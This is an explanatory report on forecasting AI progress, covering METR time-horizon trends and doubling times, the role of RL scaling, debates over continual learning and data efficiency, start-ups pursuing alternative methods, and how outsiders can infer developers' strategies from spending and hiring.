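A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals about 16 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. The professionals in METR's tests come to the code fresh, so an AI with this horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for two days. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests that someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. Retrying also doesn't fix every failure. METR first put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes.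 On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and the 2026 readings

The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). METR (January 2026) later enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The doubling time depends on both the period and the tasks used to measure it.

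| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. Recent models show a faster trend on both the old and new task sets, so the new tasks don't fully explain the acceleration. They do make it look stronger, because they lowered the estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to about three and a half hours.

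The newest models are close to the limit of what these tasks can measure. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, Cotra gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Others estimated the horizon from Mythos's scores on other tests. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives about 40 hours, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives 87.

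On 20 November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of them are still improving exponentially.

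Errors in the time horizons matter less to a forecast than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large would shift a forecast by only about 1.2 doublings, or five months if horizons double every four months.

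Some doublings of an AI's time horizon may be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may have come from measuring progress by task length. That can't explain all of it, because horizons also grew quickly beyond this range, from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

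### Why scaling up RL can steepen a trend for a while

While RL is a tiny part of training, a developer can increase RL compute very quickly without buying many more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL takes 1% of a company's training compute, that total training compute quadruples every year, and that RL compute grows 40-fold every year. RL's share rises to 10% after one year and would reach 100% after two. The company has to slow down before then, because once RL takes up most of the training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total. If horizons were growing fast because RL compute was, their growth should slow too.

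*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 essay by a commentator on METR's January update, applies this reasoning to the trend. Its best guess is that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes a sizable fraction of compute spending, and may return to a seven-month doubling time. Two years at 3.5 months per doubling leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at seven months would, which is a lead of about two years at the slower rate. On this account, if growth returns to the seven-month rate, models will still reach each later horizon about two years earlier than they would have without the RL scale-up.

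There is good evidence that the change in pace is linked to the change in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including METR's horizons, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and developers train them heavily with RL. They started higher than the earlier models and improved two to three times as fast.

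The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at such conditions, in which case the lack of acceleration would fit the RL explanation, but there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. Developers had also changed several things within a few months, so these curves can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of letting models compute for longer on each problem.

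By October 2025, every major general-purpose model had RL training for reasoning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) judged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. A forecast based only on the size of the largest run would have missed those gains.

However, RL was less powerful than some people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that a large increase in RL might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Developers did make that increase, but GPT-5's horizon was only two to four hours, depending on the task set. Greenblatt found that progress had sped up, but without very large jumps.

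Inference scaling, which means letting models compute for longer when they answer, is limited by cost because someone has to pay for the extra computation in every answer. *METR Time Horizons* notes that if the philosopher Toby Ord is right that inference scaling was the main cause of recent gains, progress should soon return to its earlier rate. But Wiblin's review in July 2026 concluded that it had contributed less than people believed. Users could also afford much more of it. Todd puts the cost of a one-hour coding task at about $0.30 for an AI and $30 for a human, so a user could pay for 100 times as much computation on such a task before the AI cost more.

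### Did the pace fall back in 2026?

Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in late November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 8 hours by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives about 13. METR estimated Mythos's horizon at at least 16 hours, though the wide intervals make a single comparison weak evidence. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend, but by March that forecast already looked much too low to her. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

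The 80% horizon gives the prediction more support. At that success rate, Opus 4.6 was on the earlier trend or slightly below it. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw a burst of growth while developers scaled up RL, then a return to the old slope after OpenAI's o3. Todd proposed treating an 80% horizon of six hours for Mythos as a sign of acceleration. Ramez Naam reports a result of about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That was below Todd's threshold but about four times the figure for Opus 4.6 from two months earlier, so it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

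The prediction could still come true in 2027. The gain from RL may also be fading already, with AI's help with research making up for it. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026 to that help.

### How much the doubling time moves the date

At a constant pace, the wait is

months = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

where D is the doubling time in months. A 2,000-hour work-year is 125 times Mythos's 16 hours, or about seven doublings. The table compares this with two harder targets at 80% success. The last is the ten-year horizon that Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

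| Start and target | Doublings | Wait at 7 months each | At 4 months | At 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to 1 work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 24 months |
| 4 hours to 1 work-year, 80% success | 9.0 | 63 months | 36 months | 31 months |
| 4 hours to 10 work-years, 80% success | 12.3 | 86 months | 49 months | 43 months |

Counting from April 2026, the first row has the horizon reaching a work-year in May 2030 at the old pace of seven months per doubling, and in April 2028 at the fastest pace of 3.5 months. If the pace starts at the fastest and later falls back to the old one, the date is in between. Each month at the fastest pace achieves as much as two months at the old pace, so it makes the date one month earlier. If the fastest pace lasted until the end of 2026, the date would be about nine months earlier than at the old pace, in August 2029.

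Kokotajlo ran a similar test on the AI Futures Model in December 2025, which the AI Futures Project published with the model. With a pure exponential, in which every doubling takes the same time, the model forecast an automated coder in 2034. Shortening the doubling time to four months moved the forecast to 2030. Two forecasters who otherwise agree on the model could therefore differ by four years because only one expects the post-2024 pace to last.

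Forecasting AI Futures tried more extreme doubling times after the Mythos announcement. With the model's other settings unchanged, a doubling time of two months put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder, in August 2027, and one month put it in February 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo also expected an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) in 2027.

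### Telling the explanations apart

If the faster pace is a one-off gain, horizons should jump once and then grow at the old rate. Mythos at first looked like such a gain. It cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger, and Anthropic can't repeat an increase of that size every two months. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend of Anthropic's capability index.

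Later models made this reading harder to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but the trend's slope was steeper once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though that doesn't rule out a shift from pretraining to RL within the same total compute.

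Growth might also be inherently faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, and no exponential curve can reach infinity. Many people expect this because the planning and error correction that AI needs for tasks of several weeks should also work for tasks of several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan a project of a million lines. This seems a fair objection to the argument about skills, but it doesn't affect the argument about an infinite horizon, which leaves the timing open.

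Fitting curves to past results doesn't settle what shape the trend has. METR found that an exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A year later, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted new results about as well as its pair of straight lines.

The third possibility is that AI is speeding up the research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos's advances and concluded that AI had not helped significantly. Todd reached a similar view by calculating that if AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, whereas Mythos represented roughly six months of progress in two months. So AI's help probably doesn't explain Mythos, even if it explains much of what Anthropic built afterwards.

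Developers could provide the most useful evidence by publishing RL's share of training compute for each model. If RL gave a one-off gain, progress should slow as that share levels off, mainly in the skills that RL targets. If longer tasks are inherently getting easier for AI, doubling times should keep getting shorter, even between models with similar training compute and similar help from AI in their development. If AI's help with research is the cause, progress should speed up first at the companies with the strongest internal models, and in skills they have not specially trained for.

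### Skills that developers train for, and others

Leading developers have made coding their top priority for RL. Wiblin gives three reasons: a program can check the results, coding tools sell well, and companies want AI that can help build the next AI. METR's trend therefore measures progress on the work where developers have tried hardest, using the training method that suits that work best.

Other skills may follow a similar curve from a lower starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other fields, including self-driving and general computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If growth rates stay similar, a forecaster can treat a weaker skill as a delayed one. A skill with one-sixteenth the horizon is four doublings behind,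 or 16 months if horizons double every four months.

Internal company data suggest that the rates can differ as well. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months.

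On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Each figure is extrapolated from two points, but they agree with Naam, who puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and says it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap between OpenAI's and METR's horizons arises because OpenAI's task times come from researchers who know the code, while METR's come from professionals who don't, but this can't explain the slower growth. An agent that succeeds on more long tasks while still failing many short ones is useful to a researcher who checks its work, but a company couldn't yet replace its programmers with it.

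Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

The models did worst on the tasks that required the most judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The automated coder depends mostly on skills that METR's trend covers, but the superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste. To extend the coding trend to that milestone, a forecaster has to assume either that taste will improve as a by-product of training on checkable tasks or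 that developers will find a way to train it directly.

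## What if the milestone needs a research approach that developers are neglecting?

Trend forecasts assume that developers will eventually reach the milestone with more of the same kind of training. Some AI researchers disagree because they think people have an ability that today's systems lack and today's training can't provide. If these researchers are right, developers won't reach the milestone until they change their approach.

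The argument combines four claims:

- Necessity: the milestone requires a particular ability, such as learning from experience on the job.
- Insufficiency: current methods won't supply that ability, however far developers scale them up.
- Neglect: developers put most of their people and chips into current methods and little into alternatives.
- Slow recovery: the field will take a long time to change direction.

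Necessity and insufficiency are claims about AI, while neglect and slow recovery are claims about developers. Someone who accepts only the claims about AI can still expect a late date, because the missing method may be hard to find even if every laboratory looks for it. Blaming the delay on developers' strategy requires all four claims to be true. A forecaster who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

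### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Further training tends to overwrite older knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer.

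A model can also use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account while working, but it loses that text when the session ends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that this is a major obstacle, and he set out the case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. According to Patel, laboratories are betting that RL on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver. Optimists add that a long enough context window could hold everything a new employee learns in the first six months, so the weights would not need to change.

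Patel's main objection is that RL needs tasks that an AI can repeat many times under identical conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without being blocked. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has improved slowly at using ordinary websites and applications, even though success there is easy to check. Developers can build copies of the websites, but nobody can copy an election or a new business and run it a thousand times, so an AI would have to learn such work from a few real attempts.

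Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as hard as it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Douglas's prediction had probably not come true by late November 2026, when Patel still described models as lacking basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

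### Learning from little data

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to become competent. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

One reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a model's terabytes of weights. Another is that people also learn from sight and sound, but people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence with much less of this data.

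Larger models do learn more from the same data, so perhaps developers only need to build bigger ones. The standard formula for pretraining, from the Chinchilla study of 2022, suggests that this would not be enough:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's prediction error.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training data.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data.
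- A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments.

If a developer has divided its computing power between N and D in the best way, an infinitely large model would reach the same error with less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the study's values of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A gap of 50,000 is far larger. But the formula describes one way of pretraining on one kind of data, so it doesn't rule out large gains from better algorithms or from models that learn more within a session.

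RL is also wasteful with data. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explains that a model may make a hundred attempts at a maths problem and get three right. Training then reinforces every step of those three attempts, including the wrong turns, because the only feedback is whether the final answer was correct. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

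Low data efficiency may not matter much for common work. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so an AI can need huge amounts of practice at accounting and still be profitable. The claim that a neglected approach is necessary is therefore more plausible for milestones that include rare or unpredictable work.

### Who needs which claim

In that interview, from October 2025, Karpathy said that making agents work like real employees would take about a decade, because current agents lacked continual learning, couldn't use computers well and weren't intelligent enough. He considered these problems solvable and said the figure was an intuition from some 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed or fail. He expected the field to spend the decade working on the problems, so his estimate doesn't depend on developers neglecting them. According to FutureSearch's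 *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Karpathy said his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those common at San Francisco AI parties.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. The title of his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, summarises his view of the field. He agrees with Patel about continual learning and plans to build a model that learns from deployment. If the whole field is returning to research, though, the neglect is temporary.

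Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a different, "brain-like" kind of AI to follow language models. Shapira discusses this prospect with him in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises Byrnes as saying that a system trained to imitate can't become a continual learner, and that nobody can predict how long it will take to overcome this.

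François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, claims that developers have delayed general AI by concentrating on language models and neglecting other approaches. Forecasters can't test this claim directly because they can't observe what would have happened if the same people and money had gone elsewhere.

| Person | What is missing | Does the expected wait depend on neglect? |
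|---|---|---|
| Karpathy (October 2025) | Continual learning, computer use, general competence | No, he expected steady work on the problems |
| Patel (June 2026) | Continual learning, data efficiency | Partly, because laboratories are betting on RL instead |
| Sutskever | Continual learning, human-like generalisation | Less and less, if the field is returning to research |
| LeCun | A model of the world, and planning with it | Largely, because most of the money goes into language models |
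| Byrnes | Continual learning that imitation can't provide | Not necessarily, because the method may simply be hard to find |
| Chollet | Skill at unfamiliar problems | Yes, entirely |

### Karpathy's change of view

Karpathy doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research because he had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot, and found coding agents of little use. They kept trying to insert a standard component for coordinating several chips, although he had deliberately written his own. He concluded that agents were poor at writing code unlike anything written before, which is what AI researchers have to do.

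Karpathy soon changed his mind about the agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that by December agents were writing 80% of it. In a later post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he said that coding agents basically didn't work before that December and basically worked afterwards.

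The change concerned coding, and The Decoder reports no new date for AGI. Karpathy still found that agents built on wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. Continual learning was also still missing. But the change undermines his reason for thinking that AI would contribute little to AI research. Alberto's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026, and TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's head of pretraining as saying that Karpathy's new team would use Claude to speed up pretraining research.

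### Automating research first and finding the missing method later

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo names continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limits of current methods, and says AI may have come only a small part of the way to human level on both. But he is not sure AI needs either of them to speed up AI research dramatically, and he finds it quite plausible that greatly scaled-up versions of current systems could automate all or almost all of that research.

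Kokotajlo suggests several substitutes for the missing methods. A company could compensate for low data efficiency by training on the combined experience of all its deployed agents, which is far more than any person has. In place of continual learning, agents could keep very large collections of notes, and the company could regularly update the weights and quickly build new RL tasks for whatever the agents were failing at. He expects that once such systems have greatly accelerated research, they will soon find the missing methods.

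If this is right, the neglected approach can be necessary for general human-level AI without delaying it much, because the earlier milestone of automated research doesn't require it. The choice of milestone also mattered in a dispute over the *AI 2027* forecast. *Comments on "AI 2027"* objected that the forecast's list of gaps between benchmarks and real work left out the ability to come up with new ideas or paradigms. One of the forecasters replied that a superhuman coder hardly needs this ability. That seems a fair defence for a milestone that covers only coding, but a superhuman AI researcher would need new ideas.

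In November 2026, Patel moved close to Kokotajlo's position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. His forecast changed even though he still thought that models learned poorly on the job, and that this made them worse than people at almost everything. He remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't replace his video editor.

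He came to regard AI research as unusually easy to check. A researcher can measure whether a change to pretraining improves a model's predictions on text it has not seen. Other tests can be applied to any method, such as measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or checking whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. An automated researcher could use such tests to search for a more data-efficient method, even if it learned inefficiently itself.

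One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing good measures is most of the work, because an AI can raise a score without gaining the ability it should reflect. Patel replied that real improvements in learning usually show up in many places at once. Researchers first developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for generating text and images. This answers part of the objection, but testing for learning over months of real work would still be slow, and slow tests are the hardest to use in an automated search.

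Amodei goes further than Kokotajlo and doubts that AI needs to learn as people do. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he had held the same view of scaling since 2017. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises Amodei's view that learning within a context window falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and may be enough.

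Forecasters still disagree. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a greater than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### What the results of 2026 change

AI became much better at long software tasks without obvious progress in continual learning or world models, the supposed obstacles. Wiblin could find no advance in either that explained why Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents widely useful in late 2025. Scaling and RL had made errors rare enough for agents to complete long chains of steps. Advances in continual learning and world models therefore now look unnecessary for well-specified software projects, including many that take a person more than a day.

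The mathematical results are mainly evidence against the view that developers' current approach is insufficient. In 2025 the critic of *AI 2027* gave a leap of mathematical intuition as an example of what language models arguably still couldn't do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin notes that this was an ordinary language model with no special mathematical training or tools, and that it used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Later that year, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

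The philosopher Toby Ord replied that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this, but argues that it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. A company could therefore make a lot of progress by solving a long list of well-defined problems.

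Neither kind of result is much evidence about jobs without clear tasks. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café that an AI ran in 2026. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of office work, the best model in July 2026 met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. Results like these are consistent with a need for continual learning, but poor planning or a lack of training on such work could also explain them.

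Kokotajlo says that the past ten years have mostly consisted of AI overcoming one famous limitation after another. That is a good reason to doubt any confident claim that current approaches are insufficient, but a weaker reason to dismiss continual learning as an obstacle, since it has remained a problem while many others were solved.

### Companies betting on other methods

Several well-funded start-ups led by famous researchers are trying to compete with the largest laboratories. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when each of six such start-ups will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, if it is unreleased, if experts credibly judge it to be that good. The forecast ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

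| Company and leader | Approach | Raised so far | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever | Mostly secret research, no products | about $8 billion | April 2031 | Nov 2027 to Jul 2039 |
| Reflection AI, Laskin | Models that anyone can download | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | Jun 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines, Murati | Products for businesses | over $2 billion | January 2032 | Jul 2028 to Jun 2041 |
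| Ineffable Intelligence, Silver | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | Aug 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop, Dean | Automated research, mostly using others' models | first round still open | January 2038 | Jun 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs, LeCun | World models instead of language models | about $1 billion | June 2039 | Sep 2030 to never |

Only Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable and AMI Labs seem to be betting mainly on a different way of learning. FutureSearch's median forecasts for their computing power at the end of 2028 add up to about half a gigawatt, roughly a twentieth of the ten gigawatts planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Safe Superintelligence has only about 50 employees. If no other companies were working on alternatives, these figures would strongly support the claim that developers are neglecting them.

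The late dates are weaker evidence that the six companies' methods will fail. FutureSearch acknowledges that AMI Labs could make great progress on world models without appearing on an index of language models. FutureSearch also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious. Someone who expects language models to plateau would reject that prediction, and might expect investors to move their money to the six companies when the plateau came.

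There is much less public evidence about how much the largest laboratories spend on alternatives. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Anthropic's models as still the product of pretraining followed by RL, but this description of finished models leaves open what else the company is trying. Because experiments use so much of a developer's computing power, even a small share of the experimental computing at OpenAI or Google could exceed a start-up's entire budget. Amodei's and Douglas's remarks suggest that Anthropic was at least studying continual learning in 2025, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the start-ups' budgets as the whole effort.

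### How long neglect could delay a milestone

A neglected method has few people working on it and little experiment compute, so nobody finds out whether it works at scale. Suppose that the alternative receives a share s of the field's research effort, and that the field switches to it after T years. Using λ from the growth equation, the alternative advances at s^λ of full speed until then. Compared with switching today, the delay is

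T × (1 − s^λ)

If s is 2% and λ is 0.6, the alternative advances at about a tenth of full speed, and waiting three years to switch delays the milestone by about 2.7 years. The delay is the same whether the whole field then needs one year or ten to finish the work, provided the small group doesn't finish before the switch. Neglect can't add more than the time until the switch, although the total wait can still be very long if the problem is hard. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the field keeps growing and would have more researchers and chips by the time it switched.

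Developers have switched approaches quickly before. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and one participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took this as a sign that laboratories will innovate when existing methods bring diminishing returns. The reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that laboratories are content to scale for now but could all turn to intensive research at once if scaling stopped working.

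Developers are less likely to switch approaches while current methods keep improving the products that customers buy. The worst case for a trend forecast would be for coding scores and revenue to keep rising for years while AI systems hardly improve at learning on the job. Developers would have little reason to change direction, and forecasters could not tell from the trend that the milestone was getting no closer.

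Some historical evidence suggests that neglecting an approach delays progress, though not by decades. Patel reports Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas behind it already existed. But some neglected work is premature. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an early project called Universe, in which agents were trained to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They almost never succeeded by chance, so they had little to learn from. Similar agents work today because developers build them on language models.

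Karpathy also rebuilt a neural network that LeCun had designed in 1989 to recognise handwritten digits. Applying algorithmic improvements from the following 33 years halved its error rate, but further gains required ten times as much data and much more computation. If other neglected ideas are similar, they might have achieved little without the chips and data that the language-model boom has since paid for. Developers who turn to those ideas now can use these chips and data from the start.

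## How can outsiders tell what developers are working on?

A forecaster who assigns a probability to each strategy, as in the invented example with a 41% chance of the milestone by 2030, needs some basis for those probabilities. Developers rarely publish their full plans, so outsiders have to infer them from the companies' announcements, hiring, releases and spending.

### How far one observation should move a forecast

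Bayes' rule gives the new weight of a strategy after some piece of evidence:

P(s | E) = P(E | s) × P(s) / Σᵣ P(E | r) × P(r)

Here E is the evidence, P(s) is the old weight of strategy s, and P(E | s) is the probability of seeing E if developers follow s. The sum runs over every strategy r in the list.

Suppose a leading developer moves many of its chips from serving customers to running AI agents on its own research. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.6 under "research automation first" and 0.2 under each of the other strategies.

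| Strategy | Old weight | Probability of the evidence | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Products first | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Deliberate slowdown | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With the same conditional chances as before (60%, 30% and 10%), the forecast rises from 41% to about 50%.

A developer's promise to build AI that will transform science reveals little about its strategy. Almost any developer would make that promise, so the probability of hearing it might be 0.95 under "research automation first" and 0.90 under the other strategies. The forecast would then rise only from 41% to 41.5%. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one strategy than under another, so a routine entry in a company's accounts can be more informative than a dramatic announcement.

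A second, independent observation as strong as the transfer of chips would raise the forecast to about 56%. But two news stories based on the same leaked document count as one observation, and much of what outsiders know about AI companies' spending comes from a few documents written for investors.

### Goals, hiring, publications and products

Public goals are the earliest evidence, sometimes coming years before the work. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A goal with a date is better evidence than a vague promise, because missing it would be embarrassing. But it also attracts investors and ambitious researchers, so a company has reason to announce one even if most of its chips go to products. By contrast, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies might understate how far they have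 automated their research to avoid government intervention.

Job advertisements show which skills a company expects to need, and they appear before the new employees have done any work. They are somewhat more credible than stated goals because hiring costs money. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, suggests that a company that lays off junior engineers and hires research scientists may expect AI to take over the engineering soon. The number of researchers a company employs is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as AI makes each of them more productive, so a company may keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks that need a human. If AI improves very quickly, a company might also stop relying on its researchers well before it stops employing them.

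Publications can describe a method in detail, but they appear only after the work is finished, and the company chooses what to publish. It has reason to publish good results, which help with marketing and recruitment, and may never release weak ones. Many leading companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. A lack of papers on a method such as continual learning is therefore poor evidence that the large laboratories are neglecting it, since they would also keep quiet about a method that worked. Insiders sometimes reveal unpublished work. An employee of a leading company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand new RL environments, far more than he could have made alone.

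Product releases show where a developer put its effort some months earlier. But coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex serve both customers and AI research, so a company might build them under either a "products first" or a "research automation first" strategy.

A release can also give the wrong impression of a developer's methods. OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, which might suggest that it had lost faith in large training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI more likely wanted to release GPT-5 quickly because of competition. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more total computation to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included.

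### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power

How a company divides its computing power is harder to fake than a stated goal. A chip that is serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time, so the division shows what the company gave up as well as what it chose.

OpenAI's 2024 budget is the best-studied case. According to Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on serving customers. It also reported $1 billion for research, after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into about $5 billion for research and development.

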